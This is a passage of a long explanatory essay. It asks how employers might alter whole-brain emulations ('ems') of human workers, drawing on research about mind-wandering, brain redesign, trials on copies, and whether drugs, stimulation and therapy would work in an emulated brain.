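Psychologists study mind-wandering by interrupting people during a task and asking what they were thinking about. *The Costs and Benefits of Mind-Wandering* (Shelat and Schooler, 2026) reviews 13 years of this research. When their minds wander, people remember less of what they see and drivers brake more slowly.

The result closest to Hanson's claim comes from experiments in which people respond to targets that follow a hidden, partly random pattern. Shelat and Schooler describe two recent experiments in which people learned the pattern better when their minds were wandering. In one, this happened even as their accuracy on the task fell. In the other, the benefit was greatest when the wandering was spontaneous. Earlier studies with different tasks had found either harm or no effect. Even if the newer results hold up, learning the statistics of shapes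 on a screen is very different from noticing that your team is building the wrong product.

Creative work would be a better test, but the results conflict. Baird, Smallwood and colleagues (2012), in *Inspired by Distraction*, found that people were better at thinking of unusual uses for everyday objects after an easy task that let their minds wander. Murray, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *What are the benefits of mind wandering to creativity?*, found no such benefit in two studies with 443 participants.

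Du, Gordon and Tolmie (2025), in *The Role of Mind Wandering During Incubation*, tested 85 people and also found no effect on unusual uses. They then tried word puzzles, in which participants look for one word that goes with three others. People who had knowingly let their minds wander during the interval improved more on easy puzzles they had already seen, with a correlation of 0.39, but there were only two such puzzles. On new puzzles of moderate difficulty, people whose minds had wandered without their noticing improved less. But McDaniel, Habibi and Kaplan (2025), in *Mind wandering during creative incubation predicts increases in creative performance*, had people write two short stories ten minutes apart, and those whose minds wandered more in between improved more. Because they measured mind-wandering rather than controlling it, people who daydream more may differ in some other way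 that helped.

In the creativity experiments, any benefit came from mind-wandering between attempts at a problem, while many of the harms come from mind-wandering during a task. An employer who believed this research would want to control when Ruth's mind wandered rather than stop it altogether. People can already control their mind-wandering to some extent. In *Mind wandering on command* (2024), participants let their minds wander more or less often, as instructed. Their reaction times varied over 27 per cent more when they were told to let their minds wander 80 per cent of the time than when they were told 20 per cent.

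Alexander's stimulant tweak can be switched off, so it would suit this employer well. Ruth might concentrate without a lapse for 50 minutes and then daydream for ten, on a schedule the firm had worked out by testing copies of her. She would keep the trait Hanson defends, but would no longer decide when to use it.

### What the reply leaves standing

Hanson's argument about relationships depends on who chooses the tweaks. A worker who is good at office politics wins promotions that would otherwise go to colleagues, so Ruth has good reason to keep her social instincts if she or her clan chooses her tweaks. An employer who owns the whole team has much less reason to keep them, because most of what one copy gains by politics another loses. The employer would still want the trust and quick understanding that let people work well together, but might want to remove the rivalry if technicians could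 separate the two.

The research on breaks and mind-wandering bears on only one of Alexander's premises, that employers would get the most out of workers who never stop concentrating. It makes that premise doubtful for long projects and for jobs in which someone has to notice things nobody asked about. It gives employers much less reason not to alter an em who does short, well-defined tasks that are easy to check, and a firm could divide a good deal of work into such tasks. The reply doesn't dispute Alexander's other premises, that technicians could target tweaks at one brain region, reverse them and test them on copies.

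It doesn't mention wireheading either. A firm could accept everything Hanson says about useful traits, leave Ruth her breaks, daydreams and friendships, and still control what she enjoys. If it found that lunches with a colleague improved her code, it could make her enjoy them for only as long as they helped. Hanson could answer that curiosity, pride and affection guide good work in ways that no single reward signal could replace. That is plausible where results are hard to measure, but neither he nor Alexander offers evidence about how well a person would work while someone else controlled what they enjoyed.

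## The view that running in software would allow deep redesign

Hanson and Alexander both assume that technicians would leave the organisation of an em's brain roughly as they found it. Other writers, most of them before Hanson's book came out, thought people could also add parts to an emulated brain, replace parts with better ones, or connect one brain to another. If they are right, an em could have abilities that no amount of selection, training or medication would give a person.

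In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) doubts that emulation is an "extendible" method, meaning one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent minds. Once an emulation is accurate, more accuracy doesn't make it more intelligent. But people might then modify the emulated brain to raise its intelligence, or learn enough from it to build something better. Chalmers allows that human brains could be at a local peak, with no easy path to anything more intelligent, although he sees little reason to believe it.

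The forum post *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* offers the much stronger hypothesis that anything close to a brain emulation would quickly choose to become something else. Its plausibility depends on which changes software makes possible and how much knowledge those changes would require.

### Reading and changing any part of the brain

A program can read any of the numbers that make up a running em without disturbing the others, change that number, and later restore the old value. Nobody can do this to a living brain. An electrode, for instance, records only nearby cells and damages tissue as it goes in.

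Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggests that people could alter the software to mimic drugs, neurosurgery and genetic changes. Mimicking a drug would take an ordinary tweak. To mimic surgery, a technician would set a group of connections to zero and, unlike a surgeon, could restore them later. Mimicking a genetic change would mean rewriting the rule for a whole type of cell. That should work for genes that affect how adult cells behave, but many genes matter because they guide the brain's growth, which is already complete when an adult brain is scanned. Shulman expects most such experiments to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, and a few to make it more productive.

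In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012), Kaj Sotala thinks an em might also edit its reasoning shortcuts. People guessing how much a company will grow in five years tend to answer an easier question, how fast it has grown so far. Sotala imagines a mind that changes this habit at its source, so that it checks the easy answer before accepting it.

This would be much harder than imitating a drug. Somebody would have to find the connections that produce the shortcut, which may be spread across circuits that also do other things. Sotala accepts that a mind has to understand its own architecture to know which changes make sense, and that this may be harder for ems than for AI systems designed to be easy to modify.

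People can easily exaggerate how much freedom software gives to redesign an emulation. The Winding Number's *A review of "Age of Em" by Robin Hanson* objects that Hanson's ems are absurdly human-like. It argues that software need not age, and that an em could lose its libido without losing its drive because it "does not have hormones". But Ruth's emulated brain needs hormones, among other inputs, for her to behave like Ruth. Her programmers could supply different signals, but they would then have to find out what else the hormones did.

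### A brain too large for a skull

In a passage from *Superintelligence* (2014), which appears on the web as AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists several limits on the size of living brains. A brain has to fit in the skull, the body has to feed and cool it, and it has to be small enough for its parts to communicate quickly. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 120 metres per second, so if a signal must travel between any two points and back within ten milliseconds, the brain can be at most 60 centimetres across. That allows a volume of about 0.11 cubic metres, roughly that of 80 human brains.

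None of these limits applies directly to an em. Programmers can set the delay between two emulated cells as they like, and a larger brain needs only more hardware. Bostrom says people could easily try adding neurons to one area of an em's cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, to see what happened. He points out that fairly small differences in brain volume and wiring separate humans from other apes and have had enormous consequences.

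Creating the new cells would be simple, because the model already contains rules for every cell type. But the cells also need connections, and nobody would know which ones make them useful. Sotala and Valpola (2012) offer the best argument that nobody would have to know. In *Coalescing Minds*, they argue that most areas of the cortex use variations of a single learning procedure and can process almost any kind of information. If so, technicians could give the new cells a typical pattern of connections and let Ruth's brain learn to use them.

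Sotala and Valpola cite experiments in which brains adapted to new kinds of input. When researchers rerouted the nerve fibres from the eyes of young animals to the brain area that normally handles sound, that area developed representations of what the animals saw. Mice born with an added gene for a third light-sensitive pigment learned to distinguish colours that ordinary mice cannot, without any other change to their brains. People who receive camera images as patterns of stimulation on the tongue feel only tickling at first, but with practice the sensation starts to feel like seeing.

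From this they infer that a brain could absorb an "exocortex", an artificial extension that works by the same rules as the cortex. They expect this to take at least days, and more likely months or years, because the brain and the exocortex have to learn to interpret each other's signals. At 1,000 times human speed, Ruth could go through a subjective year of adjustment in under nine hours.

These experiments gave a brain new information to process without making the brain larger. The surgery was on young animals, the mice had the extra pigment from birth, and Sotala and Valpola say that the adult cortex loses much of its flexibility. An adult who loses the area responsible for colour vision stays colour-blind, whereas a small child probably would not. They suggest keeping the artificial part permanently flexible, but the rest of Ruth's brain would still have to learn to work with it. Sotala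 also cites studies in which larger brains go with higher intelligence, among people and across species, but those brains grew to their size naturally, so the studies are weak evidence about adding cells to a finished brain.

An alternative is to train the larger brain from scratch. *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* contrasts an em whose workings people understand with one they have copied without understanding, which mostly just breaks when they change it. If they understood the em, they could train a new version with ten times as many neurons in its cortex and replace its inborn drives with a drive to maximise a company's share price. The result would be an extremely unusual mind, but it would have none of Ruth's memories, so it would not be an emulation of a particular person.

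### Replacing part of the brain with ordinary code

In the AI Impacts extract, Bostrom says nerve cells send at most about 200 signals a second, while a modern processor runs at two billion cycles a second. Brains compensate by doing an enormous number of things at once, but anything they do in under a second takes at most about a hundred successive steps. Bostrom thinks many mental tasks would go much better if the brain could combine its pattern recognition with a computer's ability to run through long sequences of steps.

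The easiest kind of replacement wouldn't redesign the brain, because it would only reproduce what the old tissue did. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, imagines technicians replacing whole areas of a living brain with computational circuits that behave exactly like the areas they replace. Afterwards, the person thinks and acts as before. *Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads* proposes building emulations in a similar way, by training a separate neural network to imitate each region of the brain and exchange signals with the others, so the work can proceed piece by piece.

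A firm could use this method to run Ruth more cheaply. *Recursion, Magic*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), describes a close parallel, the optimising compiler, which rewrites other programs to run faster. It can't improve a program's results, because it has no information about what the program is for. A compiler for brains would likewise leave Ruth's mind unchanged, though she might be able to afford more subjective time.

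The new code would change how she thinks only if it produced better results than the old circuits. Sotala illustrates how large such improvements can be with a standard production-planning problem, which computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for about 43,000.

We shouldn't expect anything like this for most of what Ruth's brain does. Programmers can tell whether a new planning method gives the right answer because planning problems are exactly defined, but nobody has exactly defined what Ruth does when she decides which of two bugs to worry about. The best candidates for replacement are narrow tasks that people do poorly and computers already do very well, such as arithmetic and holding items in memory.

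Adding a new part would be easier than replacing an old one. Sotala discusses Yudkowsky's suggestion of a "codic cortex", which would handle computer code the way the visual cortex handles light. Ruth sees a blue cup as blue under a yellow or red lamp without working it out. Two programs that calculate the same series of numbers by different methods may look different to her, and she has to read them carefully to discover that they are equivalent. With a codic cortex, she would see that they were equivalent without working it out. Technicians might connect it like a new sense and let her learn to use it, as people learn to use the tongue display.

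Adding a part has the advantage of leaving the old circuits in place. Replacing them would be easy only if the brain were highly modular, meaning that people could change one part at a time without disrupting the rest. Imitating each region separately would make the regions easy to remove, but people would still have to work out what a better region should do.

It isn't obvious how much Ruth would gain from having the program built into her brain instead of open in a window on her virtual desk. Chalmers counts surrounding a brain with better tools as one way of enhancing it, and people already do this. A codic cortex would help by working on every page of code she looked at, including pages she had no reason to suspect, without her having to think of asking. The program wouldn't run faster inside her brain, though. If she ran at 1,000 times human speed, a one-second calculation would seem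 to her to take nearly 17 minutes either way.

### Linking and merging minds

Sotala and Valpola also describe how several minds might become one. They start from surgery that cuts the 200 to 250 million nerve fibres joining the two halves of the brain. In their account, this leaves two conscious minds, each with its own knowledge and attention. They propose the reverse, adding enough connections between two people's brains to turn two minds into one. They guess that this would take at least millions of connections, while the brain implants they found had at most hundreds. Ems would not have this limit. If one computer runs the emulated brains of two people, Albert and Bob, connecting a cell in Albert's brain to a cell in Bob's may be no different from connecting two cells in Albert's.

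They use a theory of attention called biased competition to explain what would happen next. At any moment, each area of the cortex has several possible interpretations of the signals it receives. Signals from neighbouring areas favour one interpretation, which then influences those neighbours, until most of the cortex is processing the same object or event. If Albert's and Bob's brains influenced each other strongly enough, both would settle on the same object or event, producing a single stream of attention that could draw on both sets of memories.

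Sotala and Valpola illustrate the benefit of combining minds with an economist and a physicist. Suppose their fields are connected in a way that only someone with deep knowledge of both could notice. The two won't discover the connection by talking, because neither knows what to ask the other. A combined mind might notice it at once.

If two minds shared a single stream of attention, an employer who had paid for two workers would get the work of only one. Sotala and Valpola would prefer the minds to share their memories while keeping separate trains of thought. They suggest that an exocortex could keep the patterns of activity separate and combine the lasting changes that each train of thought makes to the connections between neurons.

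Combining those changes may be hard. Suppose a connection in Ruth's brain has a strength of 0.50 when the firm copies her. A month later it is 0.56 in the copy who wrote one half of a program and 0.47 in the copy who wrote the other. Adding both changes to the original gives 0.53, which may be wrong for both sets of memories. This might not matter if the copies had mostly changed different connections, but if they had changed many of the same ones, the merged Ruth might remember neither half of the program properly.

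Hanson makes a similar objection in the Overcoming Bias post *Shulman On Superorgs*. He writes that once copies have adapted to different tasks, there may be no easy way to merge them into one mind with all their adaptations. A firm that avoided this problem by keeping a single version of each em would lose much of what the copies had learned.

Unrelated ems would have less in common. Bostrom says that minds can exchange memories directly only if they store them in a standard format, and that the first generation of brain emulations could not easily do so. *SRG 4*, a reading-group summary of *Superintelligence*, explains that this is because each brain represents concepts in its own way. Linked brains might get around this by gradually learning each other's signals, as the two halves of one brain do. Linking therefore seems the more promising of the two proposals, at least for ems who have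 the subjective months this learning would take.

If skills did come in separable pieces, minds could change much more. Sotala takes the most extreme case from Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), in which a whole population shares a small number of skill modules and individuals learn almost nothing themselves. It is hard to say what would be left of Ruth if she used somebody else's module for programming and another for conversation. But Sotala says this depends on how far skills can be separated, and he and Valpola list as an open question whether memories can move between minds without bringing values and goals with them. They also say they have left out many practical details.

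### Testing changes on copies

All these proposals require finding out which changes work. Shulman suggests doing this by trial and error. Experimenters would make thousands or millions of copies of an em, teach or alter them in different ways, and measure their work. They would use the best performers as the template for the next generation, delete the others to free up computers, and repeat the process.

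Each generation begins with the improvements of the last, so this systematic exploration would get further than a blind search through combinations of settings, though it could miss changes that help only when made together. Sotala thinks it would allow some progress, perhaps slowly, even if nobody ever found a neat theory of intelligence.

An invented trial shows how much identical copies would help. A firm wants to know whether a tweak raises output by 1 per cent. It compares a group that has the tweak with a group that doesn't, and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real (the trial's power) and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if the tweak does nothing (its significance level). The number of subjects needed in each group is approximately

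n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s ÷ d)²

where s is the standard deviation of output between subjects and d is the difference the firm hopes to detect. The figure 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level and 0.84 from the 80 per cent power.

If the subjects are different people whose output varies by 20 per cent, s ÷ d is 20 and the firm needs about 6,270 subjects in each group. If they are copies of Ruth whose output varies by only 5 per cent, s ÷ d is 5 and the firm needs about 390. Cutting the variation to a quarter cuts the number of subjects to a sixteenth. At 1,000 times human speed, the copies would finish eight hours of work in 29 seconds.

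Two copies of Ruth given the same inputs, and the same random numbers if the model uses any, would produce identical work. The firm would deliberately give them different tasks, because it needs tweaks that help with more than one bug.

The firm could test 1,000 tweaks this way with fewer than 800,000 copies. If none of the tweaks had any effect, about 25 would look like improvements by chance, but the firm could repeat the trial of those tweaks in another half-minute.

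The calculation leaves out harm that takes longer to appear. Ruth might write slightly better code on the day she gets a tweak and become severely depressed after five years of it. Sotala recognises that some modifications could cause long-term problems, and proposes testing the copies intensively over an extended period. Five subjective years would take less than two days at Ruth's speed, so the delay is not a serious obstacle. The amount of computing might be, since each copy would need about 1,800 times as much as in a one-day trial. Rare harms would also be easy to miss. If a tweak caused a breakdown in one copy in 1,000, there would be about a two in three chance that no copy in a group of 390 would have one.

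A trial also shows only the effects that the firm measures. In the same Overcoming Bias post, Hanson notes that evolution and culture have long been adapting human minds to loyal teams, so pushing ems further in that direction would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility. An employer who tested for obedience and output on routine tasks might not notice the loss until the work changed.

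The calculation also doesn't cover other clans. A firm that wants to sell them the tweak needs to know how people differ, and for that purpose 390 copies of Ruth count as one subject. Shulman expects some improvements to depend on peculiarities of the em they were tested on and others to work in unrelated ems.

Shulman thinks that improvements that don't transfer between clans would favour clans that experiment on themselves, since their discoveries would accumulate and competitors couldn't copy them. The clans best able to do this would be what he calls superorganisms, groups of related ems willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims, because their members would accept deletion when an experiment failed. Such experiments would tend to make clans less like each other and less like the people they came from.

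Even a clan with millions of willing copies would need some idea of what to try first. The interventions Shulman lists are drugs, surgery and genetic changes, which people already use or study in living brains.

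## Which present-day changes to human minds would work in an em

People already change minds through teaching, counselling, drugs, brain stimulation and surgery. Each method acts on something physical, such as a synapse, a receptor or a gland, so it can work in an em only if the em's model contains that thing or a stand-in for it. For example, a virtual pill does nothing to an em's mind unless somebody has programmed its effects.

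### What the model contains

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), sort possible models into eleven levels of detail. Their roadmap grew out of an Oxford workshop whose participants included Hanson and Koene. Level 1 describes mental functions without mentioning cells, and level 11 follows quantum interactions inside molecules. Four levels in between matter most for altering an em, and each includes everything in the one before:

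- Level 4 records how the cells connect, how strong each connection is at the moment, and when each cell fires.
- Level 5 adds the electrical properties of each cell's membrane, and whether some chemical is currently making the cell more or less responsive.
- Level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters (the chemicals that carry signals between cells) and of other small molecules.
- Level 7 adds proteins and the activity of genes.

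In an informal poll, workshop participants generally agreed that an em would need level 4, 5 or 6. Two thought that some parts might need level 8 or 9 at first, but that most of the model could run at level 4 or 5 once people had learned which details mattered.

If so, ems might become harder to drug as they became cheaper to run. Finer models need far more computing, and an em whose wage barely covers her running costs can't afford detail that makes no difference to her work. The first version of Ruth might include simulated brain chemistry for a simulated drug to act on, while later versions might include only connection strengths.

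A coarse model still has to reproduce the effects of the brain's chemistry. By 2008 neuroscientists knew of about ten major neurotransmitters and more than 200 neuromodulators, which adjust how cells respond to other signals. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that modelling these interactions was probably crucial, because they affect mood, learning and perception. Lifeboat Foundation's *Reexamining the neurobiological correlates of subjective experience for whole-brain emulation (slides)* (2025) describes a workshop talk about brain processes, beyond the cells' electrical signals, that operate over anything from milliseconds to years. A model that left out the slow processes might reproduce Ruth's next sentence but not her mood a month later.

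Koene raises a more basic objection in *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He says the roadmap concentrates on gathering data about the brain's structure and does not explain how to work out the behaviour of a component whose internal workings nobody knows. He considers that problem fundamental to any question about levels of detail. It also matters for tweaks, because modellers could fit a simple rule to a cell's everyday behaviour and still not know whether the rule holds when a drug pushes the cell outside its usual range.

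### Changes that work through experience

Teaching and practice change the connections between nerve cells. Any useful em would also have connections that change with use. One of Sandberg and Bostrom's tests of a successful emulation is that it can learn everything a human can. Ruth could therefore study in the ordinary way.

Long courses of study require a more complete model than short ones because the brain's structure changes over time. The tiny spines that carry many synapses can appear or vanish within hours or days, cells grow and lose branches over months, and a few regions of the adult brain add new cells. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that modellers could probably ignore the new cells if an emulation has to work for only a few days. A simpler model might be adequate for a copy of Ruth who exists for an hour to fix one bug, but not for one who spends ten subjective years learning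 a new family of chips.

Physical skills are a separate problem because some learning happens in the spinal cord. If the technicians scanned only Ruth's brain and attached a generic cord, she might need months of subjective time to regain control of her body, like a patient recovering from a spinal injury. Scanning her cord too would avoid this and add very little work.

Psychotherapy also works through learning. Suppose Ruth panics whenever she has to present her code. A therapist could talk to her and have her practise in front of a virtual audience, as with a biological patient. At 1,000 times human speed, the roughly 140 days needed for twenty weekly sessions would pass in less than three and a half hours, so the therapist would have to be an em too. The firm could try different therapists on different copies and keep the one who improved most.

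Meditation would work in an em for the same reason, because it is practice in directing attention. Many kinds of meditation focus on the breath, so for those Ruth would need a virtual body that breathes convincingly.

### Changes that act on cells and chemistry

Electrical stimulation is almost as easy to transfer. Surgeons treat some brain disorders with deep brain stimulation, in which an implanted electrode sends current into nearby cells. Even a level 4 model tracks how close each cell is to firing, so a technician could enter the same current as a number. Magnetic stimulation uses a coil outside the head to create currents in the brain, which a technician could also enter without simulating a magnet.

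A weaker technique, transcranial direct current stimulation, passes a small current between electrodes on the scalp, which makes the cells beneath them somewhat more likely to fire. Sandberg and Bostrom think an emulation might need to include electric fields in the tissue. If it left them out, the technician could still make cells more likely to fire and choose exactly which ones, whereas scalp electrodes affect a whole patch of brain.

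The cutting in brain surgery is easy to reproduce in an em, since a technician can delete any cells or connections. Much of what follows a real operation, such as swelling and scarring, would be missing. The rest of the brain would adapt to the loss only as far as the model's rules for learning and growth allowed.

Hormones come mostly from outside the brain, so emulating their effects requires a model of the body's chemistry as well as cells that respond to it. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that the body contains roughly 2,000 to 2,500 kinds of small molecules. They expect a model of them to be fairly simple compared with the brain, because most of the concentrations change over seconds or longer. But steroid hormones such as testosterone and cortisol act largely by switching genes on and off. To respond to them as a person would, Ruth would need a level 7 emulation or a set of rules that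 imitated the effects of that switching.

Exercise has the same problem. If Ruth runs in a virtual park, she experiences running and may enjoy it. But much of the benefit of exercise to a living brain comes from blood flow and from chemicals that the muscles and other organs release, and she gets none of that benefit unless her virtual body supplies the signals.

Sleep is partly a pattern of brain activity, and Sandberg and Bostrom list deep sleep among the basic kinds of activity a working emulation should produce. Ruth would therefore get tired and nod off. Whether she woke refreshed would depend on how well the model reproduced whatever sleep restores.

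As the discussion of Shulman's proposals suggested, gene editing would work in an em for genes that adult cells still use, but not for those that guide the brain's growth. Better nutrition in the womb or in infancy would also come too late for Ruth. A firm that wanted these benefits would have to get them through selection, by scanning someone who had already received them.

The table sorts these methods by what an em would need for them to work.

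| Change | What it acts on | Would it work in an em? |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching and practice | Connections between cells | Directly, though long courses also need cells that grow |
| Psychotherapy | Connections between cells | Directly |
| Meditation | Connections between cells, through practised attention | Directly, with a virtual body to attend to |
| Electrodes in the brain | Electrical state of nearby cells | Directly, as added current |
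| Magnetic pulses and weak scalp currents | Electrical state of a patch of brain | Directly, once technicians work out the effect on each cell |
| Surgery | Brain tissue | Directly, apart from healing |
| Drugs | Receptors, transporters and enzymes | Only if the model includes that chemistry; otherwise by approximation |
| Hormones | Receptors and gene activity | Only if the model includes that chemistry; otherwise by approximation |
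| Sleep | Brain activity and slower chemical recovery | Falling asleep, directly; recovery, only if the model includes it |
| Exercise | Blood flow, muscles and chemicals from the body | Only if the virtual body sends the same signals |
| Editing genes that adult cells use | Proteins | Only if the model includes what those proteins do |
| Editing genes that guide growth | The developing brain | Not at all in an adult scan |

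### One drug at two levels of detail

Methylphenidate (Ritalin) illustrates what "by approximation" means. Nerve cells release dopamine and noradrenaline, then take them back in through molecular pumps called transporters. According to *The Dark Side of “Smart Drugs”*, a 2025 review, methylphenidate blocks this reuptake, so more of both chemicals stays outside the cells. The example below follows only the dopamine and uses invented numbers.

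A level 6 model keeps a running figure for the dopamine in each small volume of tissue. Suppose the cells around one volume release 140 units per second, and the transporters remove dopamine at a rate of seven times whatever amount is present. The amount settles where release and removal balance:

amount = release ÷ removal rate = 140 ÷ 7 = 20 units

To give Ruth the drug, a technician adds a dose that blocks half the transporters. The removal rate falls to 3.5, and the dopamine settles at 40 units. The model then works out how many of the dopamine receptors on nearby cells are occupied:

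share occupied = amount ÷ (amount + K)

where K is the amount that would occupy half of them. If K is 60, the share rises from 20 ÷ 80, or 25 per cent, to 40 ÷ 100, or 40 per cent. From there the model's ordinary rules take over and the cells change how they respond to other signals.

Nobody has to tell the model what methylphenidate does to attention. It also produces effects that the technician didn't ask for. Each burst of dopamine now takes twice as long to fade, for example, and so drifts further and reaches more distant cells. (Sandberg and Bostrom cite simulations in which a single release was detectable up to 20 thousandths of a millimetre away and halved every tenth of a second.)

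A level 4 model has no dopamine and no transporter for the drug to block, so the technician has to know already which cells respond to dopamine and by how much. If going from 25 to 40 per cent occupancy makes certain connections 6 per cent more effective, the technician multiplies their strengths by 1.06 for four hours and then sets them back. The 6 per cent figure has to come from experiments on living brains or from running the finer model first. A single multiplier also leaves out the longer bursts and the drift, unless the technician adds rules for them.

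Neither model captures all the effects of repeated doses. Over days or weeks, cells respond to a drug by making more or fewer receptors. This process involves genes and proteins, so simulating it requires level 7. An em running at a coarser level might never develop a tolerance to stimulants, which would benefit her employer. But antidepressants alter the brain's chemistry within hours and usually take weeks to lift a person's mood. If the improvement depends on slow changes that the model leaves out, a simulated antidepressant wouldn't work on Ruth, and her technicians would have to find the drug's eventual effect and impose it directly.

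### How strong the present methods are

An em might gain little from Alexander's permanent stimulant, because such drugs seem to give only a small benefit to healthy people who have slept. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Carl Roberts and colleagues, 2020) combined trials of single doses. Methylphenidate improved performance by 0.21 standard deviations on average, enough for a typical person taking it to outscore about 58 per cent of people taking a placebo. Its effect was larger on recall (0.43) and sustained attention (0.42). Modafinil's average effect was 0.12, and the researchers found no reliable benefit from a form of amphetamine.

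An earlier meta-analysis by Repantis and colleagues was more encouraging. *Pills or Push-Ups?*, a 2015 review, quotes its estimate of methylphenidate's effect as 1.4 standard deviations. But *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* (2018) reports that this benefit was for memory, and that attention and executive function, which includes planning and self-control, did not improve significantly. *Pills or Push-Ups?* concludes that methylphenidate, modafinil and caffeine are no more effective than computer training, exercise and sleep.

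Sambeth, Toth and Blokland (2025), in *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting*, tested the drug on a task closer to real work. They had 75 people study one day and sit an exam the next. One group took 20 milligrams before studying, another took the same dose before the exam, and a third took only placebos. Neither the volunteers nor the researchers knew who had received what. The drug didn't improve exam performance in either group that took it.

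The trial rules out a dramatic benefit but not a modest one. By the earlier formula for trials on copies, groups of about 25 have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if it is at least 0.8 standard deviations. To have the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.21 standard deviations, the trial would have needed about 356 people in each group. At 1,000 times human speed, Ruth's firm could run that two-day trial in about three minutes.

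Other studies suggest that stimulants increase energy and willingness to work more than they increase ability. In *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people* (2016), a range of doses made no difference to any of the mental abilities tested, but people felt better. Many people scored at or near the maximum on the attention test, which left no room to see an improvement. *The Dark Side of "Smart Drugs"* describes research in which methylphenidate made people more interested in monotonous work such as maths exercises. An employer might value that effect even without any gain in ability.

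Stimulants help tired people more than rested ones. *Stimulant abuse as a coping strategy* (2022) reports that they increase alertness and shorten reaction times in healthy volunteers, with larger effects in those who have gone without sleep, and that any improvement in memory may come simply from being more awake. *Multidisciplinary cognitive performance optimization for mission-critical decision makers* (2025) gives a much more favorable assessment, describing stimulants as potentially "extremely effective" for fatigue, sustained attention and speed. It also recommends experimenting with doses and timing, because people respond so differently. But an employer can restart Ruth from a well-rested copy, which removes much of the fatigue that makes stimulants useful.

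Drugs can be much better at suppressing a mental function than at improving one. In *Incidence of Sexual Dysfunction Associated With Antidepressant Agents* (2001), Angel Montejo and colleagues studied 1,022 outpatients whose sexual function had been normal before they took an antidepressant. About 59 per cent developed a sexual problem, and 71 per cent of those taking Paxil did. The study had no placebo group, and depression itself can reduce desire, so the drugs may not have caused every case. Even so, the effect is far larger than any found for stimulants on thinking, and it supports Alexander's view that reducing desire would be easy.

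Reduced desire might also weaken love indirectly. An interviewee in Nautilus' *The Brave New World of Chemical Romance* suggests that people who lose interest in physical intimacy release less oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, and may grow less attached to their partner over time. The interview gives no trial results. In an em, this would happen only if the model included the hormone and the cells' response to it, so whether a tweak to Ruth's libido also ended her marriage could depend on how detailed the model was.

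Deep brain stimulation is the nearest thing people have to Alexander's tweak aimed at one small region. In some people with Parkinson's disease it stops a tremor within seconds, but its record with moods is less impressive. Paul Holtzheimer and colleagues (2017), in *Subcallosal cingulate deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression*, implanted electrodes in 90 people whom other treatments had failed to help. For six months they switched the current on for 60 of them and left it off for the other 30, without telling the patients which group they were in. Depression fell by at least 40 per cent in 12 of the 60 patients with the current on (20 per cent) and 5 of the 30 with it off (17 per cent).

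School may be the method that makes the most lasting difference to intelligence. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, combined 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people. An extra year of education raised IQ by between one and five points, depending on how researchers separated the effect of schooling from the tendency of clever children to stay in school longer. A gain of three points is 0.2 standard deviations, about the average benefit of a dose of methylphenidate, but the drug's effect wears off by the evening.

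At 1,000 times human speed, a year of school takes less than nine hours, so Ruth could complete ten years within a week. The studies give no reason to expect that she would gain three points for each year, or 30 in total. They mostly compared young people whose amount of schooling differed slightly, while Ruth is in her forties, has a degree, and belongs to a clan that an employer chose for its ability. More study would teach her more about chips, which may be all the firm wants.

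### Would simulated versions be much stronger?

In the Slate Star Codex review, Alexander writes that tweaks based on psychiatric drugs would "necessarily be much stronger and more versatile". The evidence for greater versatility is better than the evidence that they would necessarily be much stronger.

His first reason is that ems have no bodies to harm. *Safety of Stimulants Across Patient Populations* (Oliva, Prudente and colleagues, 2025) combined 93 randomised trials and found that patients on stimulants had more adverse events than those on placebos. Some common side effects of stimulants, such as a racing heart, would not matter to an em. Others, including anxiety, come at least partly from the brain, and high doses of amphetamine can make people paranoid. A technician could give Ruth a dose that would have stopped her biological heart, but her emulated brain would respond to it as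 badly as her biological brain would have.

The effect of a faithfully simulated drug is also limited, because receptors fill up. In the worked example, doubling the dopamine raised the share of occupied receptors by only three fifths, and filling every receptor would raise it to four times the starting level. To go further, the technician would have to stop imitating the drug and multiply the signal itself, which software could make 50 times as strong. But no patient has ever been in that state, so medical experience would be little help in predicting the result, and a brain that copes well with age and injury may be fragile under changes it never had to survive.

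Alexander's second reason is that technicians could treat one part of the brain and leave the rest alone. This would remove many side effects, but some come with the benefit even when only one area is treated. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* (2020) describes an experiment by Iuculano and Cohen Kadosh in which people learned to use unfamiliar number symbols while weak currents stimulated their brains. Stimulating one area helped them learn but made what they had learned less automatic. Stimulating another area did the reverse. More precise targeting would not have avoided this trade-off, because it came from stimulating those particular areas. Ruth's firm might avoid it by stimulating the first area while she learns in the morning and the second in the afternoon, if the two effects turned out to be separable in time.

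The depression trial is more awkward for him because it suggests that being able to reach any part of the brain doesn't help without knowing which part to reach. Surgeons put the current where they wanted it, but it made very little difference over six months, presumably because the target or the settings were wrong for many patients.

Alexander's third reason, trials on copies, is his strongest. A firm could try thousands of targets and settings on copies of Ruth, which no surgeon can do with patients, and would soon learn which suited her.

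Simulated versions of today's methods would therefore probably be much stronger where those methods work by suppressing something, as Paxil does. Today's drugs do little to improve thinking, so the firm would have little to strengthen, and any large gain would have to come from tweaks nobody has yet found.

### Bostrom's digital drugs

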